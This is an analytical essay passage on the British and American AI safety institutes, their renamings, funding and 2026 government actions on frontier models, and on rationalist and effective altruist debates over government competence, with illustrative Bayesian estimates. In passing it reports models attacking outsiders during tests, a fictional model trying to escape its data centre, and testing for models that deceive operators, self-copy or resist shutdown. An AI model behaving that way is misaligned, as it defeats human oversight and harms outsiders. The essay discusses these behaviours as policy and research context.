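On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its assistant, Claude, in public services. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to continue working closely with the institute. The institute evidently did not lose access to Anthropic's models, but the government was now courting Anthropic as a partner in economic growth while government staff tested the company's products.

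*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put the American body's budget of $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies roughly £60 million a year for the British institute. Hogarth's reports give no figure to check against Sunak's promise to maintain the Taskforce's budget, but a government would not spend £60 million a year on an institute it was letting die.

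Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as Labour prime minister by September 2026, has been more generous. On 23 October, five days before the annual budget, his government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported, and £100 million for a separate laboratory that would use AI to detect and track biological threats. Security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had alarmed the public in the preceding months. The institute had been running one of those tests, so ministers were giving more money to a body that had just made an embarrassing mistake. Spread over three years, the £120 million would raise the institute's budget by about two-thirds.

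The UK institute's leadership changed more than its funding did. Jade Leung, who stepped back in September, had been both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office announced that she would also become security adviser to the government's new AI unit, and that Burnham would appoint another AI adviser "in due course". Losing a full-time leader who also advised the Prime Minister matters for a body with no legal powers. But Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak had appointed, was still chair when a Labour minister renamed the institute, and Henry de Zoete, who was Sunak's AI adviser, is now one of its directors under Burnham. A government that regarded the institute as the other party's project would have been unlikely to make de Zoete a director.

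### The American institute before and after Trump

President Biden's administration announced the American institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and placed it in NIST, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards but is not an enforcement body. The institute began with a fraction of the British budget, but it had the advantage that the leading companies were American and had already promised Biden to share information about their models. By August 2024 it had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in the autumn it tested their models jointly with the British institute.

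The American institute then faced a much harder test under Trump than its British counterpart had under Labour. Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI policy, and he revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. The press reported that month that NIST was about to dismiss hundreds of recently hired staff, which threatened an institute little more than a year old. It is unclear how many people the institute lost.

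On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American institute would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He gave openly political reasons in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), complaining that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint was odd because the institute's agreements were voluntary and nobody had to follow its guidance.

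The duties listed under his statement were less dramatic than the statement itself. The institute would stay in NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American models with those of rival countries, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems, and represent the United States abroad against what the department called burdensome regulation of American technology. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the result as more attention to commercial AI's potential alongside continued work on safety and vulnerabilities.

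Lutnick's list differs from Kyle's letter on one point of substance. Kyle raised the possibility that models might become dangerous without human direction, while the American list mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' AI. Thirteen months later, American models attacked outsiders during the British institute's tests.

The American institute's reach nevertheless grew. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied models with weakened safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. MeriTalk, a government technology news service, reported that the institute had also renegotiated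 its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the new administration's priorities. NIST did not describe the changes.

NIST also announced that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models still unreleased. That is an impressive total for $10 million a year, but NIST's description of the work covers assessments after release as well as before, so 40 is not the number of unreleased models that companies handed over. Outsiders also can't readily tell how thorough each evaluation was. The British institute's figure of more than 30, from December 2025, counts models rather than evaluations, so the two figures do not show which body did more.

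The institute's leadership was already unstable by then. The Commerce Department had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, presided over the May announcement and resigned in July after three months. His resignation left federal oversight of AI "without a permanent head", according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would act as head. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

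The institute also suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support. The company may simply have wanted an expert and friendly examiner, but it would have had no reason to make the request if it thought the institute was useless.

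In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration would move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and to the National Cyber Director, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the institute about six months earlier. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By then the institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had ordered the government in September to call AI "super intelligence". *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term "more aspirational than accurate".

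Observers disagree about whether the move to the White House is good for the institute. ABC News quoted critics who feared that officials might alter or bury inconvenient findings to please the technology industry. Others hoped that working closer to the president would bring prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right, because an agency can gain influence inside a government by giving up its ability to contradict that government in public.

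### How Washington held models back in 2026

While the institute was losing its directors, other parts of the American government were starting to use compulsion. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (the main American electronic spying agency) and CISA, which protects civilian networks, 60 days to devise secret tests of models' hacking abilities. The tests would determine which systems counted as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, had only a consulting role, though its institute had more experience of testing these companies' products than anyone else in government.

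Developers would then give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release, under a framework the administration called voluntary. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points to a clause stating that nothing in the order authorised "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The commentary argues that the order still built much of what a compulsory system would need, because the government would have its own way of measuring when a model had become dangerous.

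Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration used a different power, issuing an export control directive that barred every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban covered foreign customers in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had concluded it could comply only by switching both models off for everybody.

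The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The department had already loosened the restrictions slightly on 26 June, when it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations, as the intelligence firm Stratfor noted. OpenAI confirmed the same day that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, though it did not believe such arrangements should become the long-term default.

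Adam Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. His article *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in Lawfare, a website on national security law, lists what the administration has left unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. The second question had already come up in practice in Britain that September. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same case, but its publisher, the Center for American Progress, is the progressive think tank where Conner has led technology policy, so the two articles amount to one opinion. Agreement from the right is stronger evidence. *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation published the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was really "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval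 regime".

That description is accurate about the effect on companies. They had learned in June that the government could close a product overnight, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request from the same officials almost as an order. The description is less accurate about how the system worked. A medicines regulator tells companies in advance what they must show and gives them a decision they can contest. The directive against Anthropic came after Fable 5 was on sale, and it applied to users by nationality, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's approach a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual cases without clear rules.

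The secrecy continued after June. The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over the key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November.

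A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had a less flattering explanation for the ban, suspecting that the model had not seriously frightened officials and that they were punishing Anthropic. The company had been quarrelling with the administration for nearly a year over limits on the military use of Claude. If the commentator is right, the episode shows that the state can coerce an AI company, but is little evidence of whether it can recognise a dangerous model. The pressure on OpenAI two weeks later weakens this theory, since OpenAI had no comparable feud, though officials may have wanted to look consistent.

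The American government did constrain developers, which pessimists had thought governments would not do. It stopped a frontier model within days, using an existing law, and got a second company to limit its release without a formal order. We cannot judge whether these actions were well informed while the reasons and the tests are secret, and the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the ban as chaotic. The actions are also better evidence of willingness than of new skill, because the export control powers existed before 2026 and the government had not chosen to use them against a released AI model in this way.

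### Three readings of the new names

The 2025 renamings could mean that the institutes had lost the ability to do their work, that they kept the ability but their governments gave them different goals, or that a more acceptable name let the old work continue. The evidence does not favour the same explanation in both countries.

A loss of capacity is the least convincing explanation of either renaming. Britain's technical staff more than tripled between 2024 and 2026, and the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards in far greater depth after February 2025 than before. In the United States, Kelly's departure and the threatened dismissals came shortly before the change of name and fit the pessimistic reading. But that summer the institute's staff found the two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and within a year they had agreements with five companies, up from two. Agencies that have lost their capacity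 do not usually produce that kind of work. The clearest signs of decline (the sacked director, the end of publication, the transfer of senior officials) all date from 2026 and began ten months after the renaming, so the new name does not easily explain them.

There is much better evidence of a changed political aim in America. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School, interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. Lutnick's statements, the new duty to oppose foreign regulation and the renegotiated agreements support this interpretation. Britain's politics changed too. In his Munich speech, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised growth, but he also conceded that Britain could not have the growth without mitigating the risks. The institute lost its work on bias,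 but what it tested changed little.

The most charitable interpretation is that renaming the institutes around "security" and "standards" let safety researchers continue their work. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and attributed it to support from both parties. In Britain, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth insisted that its focus had been on security from the start.

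Officials would be expected to say that, so their claim should be checked against what the institutes did. The institutes' joint tests in late 2024, under the old names, already concentrated on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, which are nearly the subjects the new names suggest. After the British institute changed its name, it hired a head of alignment and published tests of whether models could copy themselves. This work belongs to "safety" in the old sense and has little to do with ordinary crime. A government that wanted to end research on losing control of AI would not have done either.

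In Britain, the change seems to have been mostly one of name, though the institute also dropped bias as a subject. In the United States, both the name and the aim changed, but the testers went on doing much the same technical work. We can only guess whether anyone chose the new names to protect the work. The timing makes it plausible for Britain, since Kyle announced his change 25 days after Trump revoked Biden's order, when "AI safety" had become an awkward phrase in Washington.

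The American case is more informative than the British one about whether government efforts last, because the new president disliked his predecessor's AI policy and could easily have closed a small office with no powers. He kept it, and it did useful work for at least a year. Someone who expected governments to be incompetent would have predicted that he would close it or keep it in name only. What it has done since the summer of 2026 is much harder to know, because it no longer publishes the reports that would show it.

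## How did rationalists and effective altruists read the episode?

Rationalists and effective altruists at first distrusted the British unit. By November 2023 some of them thought that it and similar moves elsewhere showed that their movement had badly misjudged governments. Others thought the movement deserved much of the credit for these moves.

### Suspicion, then Hogarth's essay

When ministers announced the £100 million for the Taskforce in April 2023, a poster on the EA Forum guessed that the money would do more to advance AI than to make it safe, since the government was also putting £900 million into computing power. A reader replied that British ministers seemed to have no idea how dangerous AI could become, and that the sum was too small to make Britain a major player anyway. On LessWrong, one participant saw the announcement as Britain paying to join a global arms race and called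 it "safety-washing", the use of safety language to make ordinary AI development look responsible.

The person who started the LessWrong discussion agreed that the April announcement looked like that, but told the doubters to read Hogarth. In a newspaper essay, Hogarth had called for "significant regulation by governments". He wanted to turn the AI companies into something like CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run jointly, and to have legislators question executives under oath about how soon they expected "God-like" AI. He had also signed the open letter asking for a pause in training the largest models. His annual report on AI cited LessWrong, and another reader who checked found ten to fifteen of the site's posts among the sources for its safety section.

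The sceptic conceded a little but had learned not to trust this kind of evidence. People who fear AI may join a project that speeds it up because they want influence later, hope to limit the damage, or think going faster is safer. Another reader pointed out that Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, had also shown he knew about AI safety.

The doubters had understood the April announcement correctly, and nobody on a forum could have known that Sunak would soon change the unit's purpose. But the people who looked up Hogarth made the better forecast, because the unit tested frontier models and never built one.

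### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who had earlier checked Yudkowsky's claims about Japan, published the fullest case for a change of mind on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett 2023) starts from a premise that he found in many stories about AI catastrophe, usually unstated, and called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". The premise is that society will ignore the danger and nobody will impose serious safety rules unless researchers from the rationalist and effective altruist communities somehow change this.

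Barnett found the assumption stated explicitly in a 2022 story by Marius Hobbhahn about the coming decades. In the story, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, a model tries to escape from its data centre, and the public forgets each incident as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, who had warned against "sleepwalk bias" since 2016, objected that people understand oil spills and would be much more frightened by harm from a new, poorly understood and fast-improving technology. Barnett thought that 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point.

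Barnett also explained why the assumption had once seemed reasonable. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had described a scenario he called "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team's program becomes able to rewrite itself and quickly surpasses human ability. In that scenario, governments have nothing to regulate until it is too late. So some of the pessimism about governments rested on a belief about how AI would arrive, and it lost much of its support once AI arrived as a series of famous products from very large companies.

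Barnett then listed what had happened in 2023: President Biden's executive order on AI, the British summit, the statement by leading scientists on the risk of extinction, a hearing in Congress, the letter calling for a pause, and heavy press coverage. All this happened while AI's effect on the economy was still tiny. He inferred that rules would tighten as the systems grew more capable, and that substantial regulation would probably come without further pressure from his readers.

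Unusually for this debate, he gave a numerical estimate, a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for catching deception in the most powerful models. Examples included testing a model in a simulation, questioning it after altering its internal settings, and having a separate "lie detector" model judge its answers.

Based on this forecast, Barnett advised effective altruists to worry less about whether regulation happens and more about whether it is any good. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed with strong support from both parties. The act banned getting round copy protection even where the copying itself was legal, and some people argue that it discouraged cryptography research around the world. Barnett was unenthusiastic about mass campaigning and wanted people to move to problems that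 regulators would probably neglect, such as the slow drift of AI systems' values over the long run.

### How much of his case was British?

Very little of Barnett's evidence came from Britain. He mentioned the summit once, in a list, and did not mention the Taskforce or the institute, which ministers launched the day after he published. His main example was Biden's executive order. In a footnote he quoted Aaron Bergman, who thought that, seen from 2018, the chance of the American government doing anything so good was about 1%. Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later. The British institute would have been a more durable example, but it would have supported a more modest conclusion because it does not regulate anyone.

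Barnett had considered that officials might mishandle deceptive AI systems either because they didn't worry about deception at all or because superficial tests reassured them. On 7 November, a commenter called SammyDMartin replied that the new institute planned to test for models that deceive their operators, copy themselves and adapt to attempts to stop them. The commenter concluded that the first possibility was "empirically falsified", and that the second nearly was too because the institute meant to work with Apollo Research, which takes deception very seriously.

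The claim about indifference has held up, since the institute went on to run such tests. The claim about false reassurance was premature, since nobody could tell from the plans of a five-day-old institute how ministers would react to a reassuring test result. No British minister has yet had to decide whether to allow a release based on such a result.

Barnett's own forecast is still unresolved. He expected governments to get tougher as models got stronger, which seems to fit the United States in 2026, when officials used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. But they improvised that measure, and neither it nor that year's voluntary testing scheme was about deception.

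The idea of regulation by default looks less plausible in Britain, where the law that Labour promised still does not exist. The EA Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes the legislative response as slow "and in many places moving backwards", citing the stalled British bill and the European Union's decision to delay and trim its AI Act. It also cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. If public worry led to regulation by default, we would expect more laws by now.

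In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett was still predicting a strong response in April 2024, and by then he feared too much regulation more than too little, because he thought most technologies end up over-regulated. Events in Britain have not borne him out, but the American export ban is closer to the clumsy intervention he feared.

### "Slightly encouraging"

Several people who accepted Barnett's facts did not feel much better. One LessWrong reader found the government moves only slightly encouraging, because they made it a little more likely that states might one day agree to stop AI development altogether. The reader thought little short of a stop would help much, since engineers do not understand AI systems the way they understand other dangerous machinery. The reader also suspected that people disagreed about governments mostly because they disagreed about how hard alignment is.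 Barnett had said something similar about his own opposition to a pause.

On the EA Forum, Greg Colbourn made the same complaint about Britain in particular. He worried that a moratorium had been "off the table" at Bletchley Park, and thought society was accepting a risk of catastrophe from AI at least a thousand times higher than it would accept from nuclear power.

This is Soares's position again, and the institute's success does little to weaken it. Someone who thinks only a worldwide halt would be enough can agree that Hogarth hired brilliantly and still expect disaster. By that standard, governments have made little progress in three years. The American ban kept two finished models off the market for less than three weeks, and nobody stopped Anthropic from training the next ones.

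Harrison Durland's argument was easier to test. He agreed that the events of that autumn should move pessimists such as Soares, but he wanted case studies showing how often political talk leads to action. He feared that action on AI would be delayed, watered down or diverted to lesser risks, and that governments would then move on to the next crisis. Action was delayed, and critics of the 2025 renaming would say it was also partly diverted. But the British government did not move on, and it kept funding the institute under three prime ministers.

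A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* thought the Bletchley declaration "super vague" and predicted that a government might pass mostly sensible rules but leave a huge hole for models that anyone can download. The commenter was right about the gap, which MPs were still complaining about in November 2026, but Britain had not passed the mostly sensible rules.

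### Was the pessimism libertarian?

A user called JWS, replying to Barnett on the EA Forum, tried to explain why the community had gone wrong. JWS wrote that San Francisco Bay Area rationalists are largely libertarians who think badly of the state on principle, so they assume it is incompetent and won't act. JWS admitted that this was a broad stereotype, and also blamed a taboo on discussing politics, a belief that AI would take off too fast for governments to matter, and a habit of treating the danger as purely technical.

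Barnett answered that he shared much of that background and it had led him to the opposite forecast. Libertarians usually complain that governments regulate too much. Anyone who believes this should expect officials to regulate a frightening new technology quickly, and perhaps badly. Alexander's essays on the FDA fit this expectation better than a prediction of inaction, because they describe an agency that blocks too much. Libertarian leanings may well explain why rationalists expected bad rules, but not why so many expected none.

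JWS more usefully suggested that Bio Anchors and the Compute-Centric Framework, two of the best-known efforts to forecast advanced AI, should state "in glowing neon letters" that they had no way to represent governments reacting to what they saw. If a model leaves out politics, its forecasts will show politics making no difference, whatever the forecaster thinks of the state.

SammyDMartin's diagnosis seems the best. People who found AI's importance obvious in 2021 saw governments do nothing and mistook a lack of concern for a lack of state capacity. Most officials had not yet found the evidence convincing, and once they did, they would act on it, though not necessarily well. Sunak's change of course after meeting the company heads fits this closely.

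### Did it "just happen"?

A LessWrong reader objected that none of these policies "just happened". People in and around the AI safety community had worked hard for them, the reader argued, and should do more of the same. On the EA Forum, Ulrik Horn made the same argument, citing a survey-based ranking of think tanks that put the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Future of Life Institute, both close to effective altruism, above the much older Chatham House on AI. Siebe Rozendal warned against relying on that ranking, because some obscure institutes also did well in it, but agreed that the community's earlier work had made it easier for famous scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to speak out.

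Another reader tested the claim by looking at places where the community had little influence. China issued rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022, and in 2023 it required companies to examine training data and attack their own models to find faults. The European Union had drafted its AI Act before many politicians had heard of extinction risk. So governments regulate AI without help from rationalists. But a third participant noted that the Chinese standard for those attacks did not cover catastrophes, and the reader who had raised the Chinese example thought that Biden's order showed the community's influence. This evidence suggests that outsiders influence what a government looks for more than whether it acts.

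The British record supports that reading fairly well. Ministers wanted an AI unit anyway, but it turned to safety only after Sunak had met the company heads, and he then chose a man whose work cited LessWrong to lead it. Several of its early partners and recruits came from small organisations formed around the same worries. That autumn *AI 36 in the background*, an issue of a rationalist newsletter, listed openings at the Taskforce alongside those at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes.

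The institute is mostly a test of the British state with outside help. This weakens it as evidence of government competence less than it might seem to, because governments always draw on outsiders for new technical work, as Britain did when it hired a venture capitalist to buy vaccines. The government also had to know which outsiders to ask and make them offers before the companies hired them. One LessWrong sceptic of an AI ban had asked how an office that approved programs would ever find staff who could tell dangerous code from harmless code, and Britain did find such staff, at least for testing.

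The institute's dependence on an existing community matters more when people apply the lesson elsewhere. In 2023 Britain could hire from a group that had spent years worrying about this risk, and some of its members were willing to take a large pay cut to work on it. The Incubator for AI had no such group to draw on and struggled to fill its posts. A government facing a danger that nobody has prepared for might do much worse than Hogarth did.

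The objection also weakens Barnett's argument more than it weakens the case for the British state's competence. If the institute needed the community's people and ideas, regulation "by default" is the wrong description of what happened, and following the advice to stop pushing could have removed one of the causes. The institute has since grown and drawn leaders from elsewhere in government, so it probably relies less on the community now.

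### Working with governments after 2023

Some of the pessimists conceded that they had been wrong. In a separate LessWrong exchange, one participant admitted they had been gloomy about policy from about 2018 to 2021, partly because they trusted Yudkowsky's rhetoric where no clear model backed it up. The participant still thought governments would likely do something catastrophically counterproductive within a few years.

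Others drew conclusions for people choosing jobs. *Akash's shortform* urged the governance staff of AI companies, and many of their technical researchers, to spend at least two hours thinking about alternatives and to consider very seriously whether to leave. Akash argued that competitive pressure dominates inside a company, while governments are still unsure what to do and an informed person can still influence them. The institute's record partly supports this. Its staff got OpenAI to change its safeguards, but there is no well-documented case of them getting any company to delay a release.

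*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the pessimists' view that technical people assume politicians will solve the problem, while most politicians seem to assume technical people will, for example whenever they talk of winning the race. Britain is now a poor example of this, since Burnham publicly repeated the institute's warning about the limits of present safety techniques. He then proposed an international compact rather than a law, which the pessimists could fairly cite as support for their view.

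The EA Forum post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* contradicts Barnett's advice most directly. It argues that the movement already has enough ideas and does too little to take individual policymakers from ignorance of the problem to action on it. This describes Britain in 2026 better than Barnett's view that rules will arrive on their own, because the government has the testers and their findings but still has not decided what to do with them.

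## How far should the episode move an estimate of government competence?

The episode is good evidence that a government can build a technical unit quickly, but poor evidence that it can restrain the companies the unit studies. Bayes' rule can show how large this difference is. Nobody has measured the probabilities involved, so every number in these calculations is illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

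### One institute, two updates

Claim one is that a government that tries can usually build a unit like the UK institute quickly. Suppose that in early 2023 a pessimist gives this claim a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the claim is true, an attempt turns out as well as the British one 60% of the time. If it is false, that happens 10% of the time, because even a clumsy government sometimes gets lucky with its people or its timing. Then:

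- likelihood ratio = 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6
- new odds = 0.25 × 6 = 1.5
- new estimate = 1.5 ÷ (1 + 1.5) = 60%

The pessimist now thinks the claim is more likely true than false, which is a large change to make because of one case. Most of the change comes from the 0.1 figure, which is defensible only if "as well as the British one" includes what happened after the launch, when the institute hired researchers the companies wanted, tested models before release and outlasted two prime ministers.

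Launching a unit is much easier. *Innovation labs in the public sector* (Tõnurist, Kattel and Lember, 2017) found that governments set up small teams to try out new ways of running public services partly to copy other governments and gain legitimacy. If a successful launch happens 90% of the time when claim one is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and a successful launch raises the probability of claim one from 20% to 27%. The launch therefore didn't justify becoming an optimist by the end of the Bletchley summit, even though the institute went on to do well.

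The second claim is that a government can make AI developers accept limits that go against their interests. The starting estimate is again 20%. If the claim is true, the chance of seeing an institute as good as the British one might again be 0.6. If it is false, the chance is not much lower, perhaps 0.45, because a government that could never stop a release might still run an excellent voluntary testing service. The British institute gave companies free help from skilled attackers and left the final decision on release to them. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.45, or 1.33, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.33 and the estimate from 20% to 25%.

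It would be much better evidence for claim two if a company had dropped a profitable feature because the institute objected, or had lobbied against the institute's tests and lost. No such case has come to light in Britain.

### Was Britain the best of ten?

People discuss the institute partly because it went well, and that selection effect can change how strongly its success counts as evidence of government competence. Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives an example. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

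Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. The same true report can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. If the speaker picked those three flips in advance, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads, or 89%. If the speaker mentions every head and leaves out every tail, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 against it favouring heads, or 6%.

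Suppose that ten governments independently try to build a testing body, and the pessimist hears only about the best. If claim one is false, each has a 10% chance of doing as well as Britain, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. If the claim is true, at least one success is almost certain. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 1.5, and the pessimist's estimate rises only from 20% to about 28%.

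For other inputs, call the chance of a success *a* if the claim is true and *b* if it is false, and call the number of attempts *n*. The likelihood ratio is then:

(1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ) ÷ (1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ)

With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.1, the pessimist ends up here:

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success if claim one is false | Starting from 10% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 40% |
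|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 28% | 46% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 21% | 38% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 15% | 28% | 51% |

The number of attempts matters about as much as the starting point. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute in October 2024, including Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, but the announcement they cite for this is about an agreement to launch an international network.

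Neither figure is a count of independent attempts. Araujo and colleagues conclude that the British process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain often helped the others. A country that copied Britain after 2023 therefore doesn't count as another independent attempt. The EU's AI Office is the strongest candidate for one, since the EU started designing an institution to govern AI in 2021. The number of independent attempts is probably between one and three.

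Another reason to keep the number low is that Forum users were already arguing about the Taskforce in April 2023, before anyone knew how it would turn out, and many of them expected it to be useless or harmful. If it had flopped, they would have cited it as another government failure. They picked the case before they knew the result, so it avoids the filter in Yudkowsky's example. But someone who first hears of the institute today, from a person arguing that governments are better than their reputation, has good reason to use a larger number. Yudkowsky also warns against using filtering as an excuse to dismiss every unwelcome fact.

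Looking up the other attempts is better than guessing how many there were, but known failures can lower the estimate more than suspected ones do. Under the same assumptions, a failure has a probability of 0.4 if claim one is true and 0.9 if it is false, so each failure multiplies the odds by 0.44. If the Incubator for AI counts as a failure because it missed its hiring target, the pessimist's odds fall from 1.5 to 0.67, and the estimate falls from 60% to 40%. A second such failure would lower it to 23%, nearly where it began. The Incubator did build a working team of several dozen people, so scoring it as a full failure is harsh. A range of 40% to 60% seems fair for someone who started at 20%.

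### Was 20% the right place to start?

The starting estimate depends on the reference class. The institute is a small, protected team of specialists near the centre of government, and researchers have studied such teams for years. The pessimists mostly took their estimate from the FDA and the pandemic, but the institute does not resemble a medicines regulator or a public health agency in an emergency.

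Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, argues in *Taboo “Outside View”* that a true reference class needs a large sample and a close resemblance to the case being judged. Looser comparisons are analogies, which can be useful but deserve less trust. By that standard, there is no reference class for AI testing bodies, and the studies of other small units are analogies of varying quality.

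*Digital government units* (2019), by the public administration scholar Amanda Clarke, offers the closest comparison. It examines six of the in-house teams that governments created from 2011 to repair their websites and online services, drawing most heavily on Britain's Government Digital Service. The British team came first, and the United States, Australia and Canada followed its example to varying degrees. Clarke found that the units succeeded in attracting technologists who had long preferred better-paid private work. Pessimists expected an AI unit to fail because of this recruitment problem, which Britain had overcome a decade earlier.

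Britain's improvement is striking because it started so badly. Clarke quotes earlier researchers who called the country "a world leader in ineffective IT schemes for government". Within a few years of setting up the new unit, it had a prize-winning website and topped a United Nations ranking for digital government. Someone who knew this history in early 2023 might reasonably have given claim one 40% rather than 20%, and the institute's success would have raised that estimate to between 70% and 80% for one to three attempts.

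The same research is discouraging about what happens after recruitment. Clarke says the digital units went for easy wins first, to justify their budgets. In 2017 the National Audit Office found that the British unit and the departments it served had struggled with more complicated programmes. Of 25 services the unit had chosen as showpieces, 12 were expected to bring in more than they cost within ten years and ten were not. Testing models with the companies' consent may turn out to be the AI institute's easy win, and getting companies or other departments to change what they do against their wishes would be its equivalent of the complicated programmes.

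The other worry is whether such units last. *Discovering Innovation Labs in the Public Sector* (Tonurist, Kattel and Lember, 2015), an earlier version of the study of innovation labs, identified 35 labs around the world and looked closely at 11, three of which had already closed. The true closure rate was probably higher, because closed labs are harder to find and less likely to answer a survey. Some managers put the average life of such a unit at three or four years. Managers thought that the support of a senior official or politician kept a lab open. One said their lab was "not large enough to make it harder for us to close down".

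Two later closures fit that account. Mexico City's Lab for the City opened in 2013 and closed after a new mayor was elected in 2018. Apolitical's *Public innovation labs around the world are closing* reports that its employees learned of the decision from the news. Denmark's MindLab lasted 16 years, but its former director said in Apolitical's *How Denmark lost its MindLab* that a handful of people, or sometimes one, can end such a body "with the stroke of a pen".

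The institute, counted from the funding of the Taskforce, is now about three and a half years old, the age at which the managers expected a lab to close. It has kept growing since its first sponsor, Sunak, left office. Its size probably helps, since it has about 200 staff and the labs in the study had between two and 17. This is evidence of staying power, and it is better evidence of government competence than the speed of the institute's founding, because many fashionable units start fast and few outlast the politician who wanted them.

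*Where Are 'Pockets' of Effective Agencies Likely in Weak Governance States*, a review of research on poorer countries, starts from the well-established fact that even badly governed states contain a few excellent agencies. Researchers disagree about why. Some credit the agency's leaders and others its place in the country's politics, and most of the evidence comes from case studies, which makes it hard to choose between the many hypotheses. If excellent agencies turn up in weak states, then finding one in Britain is weak evidence about the rest of the British state. It is better evidence of what happens when a government concentrates talent and political attention on one small body.

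### Would the same conditions hold for regulation?

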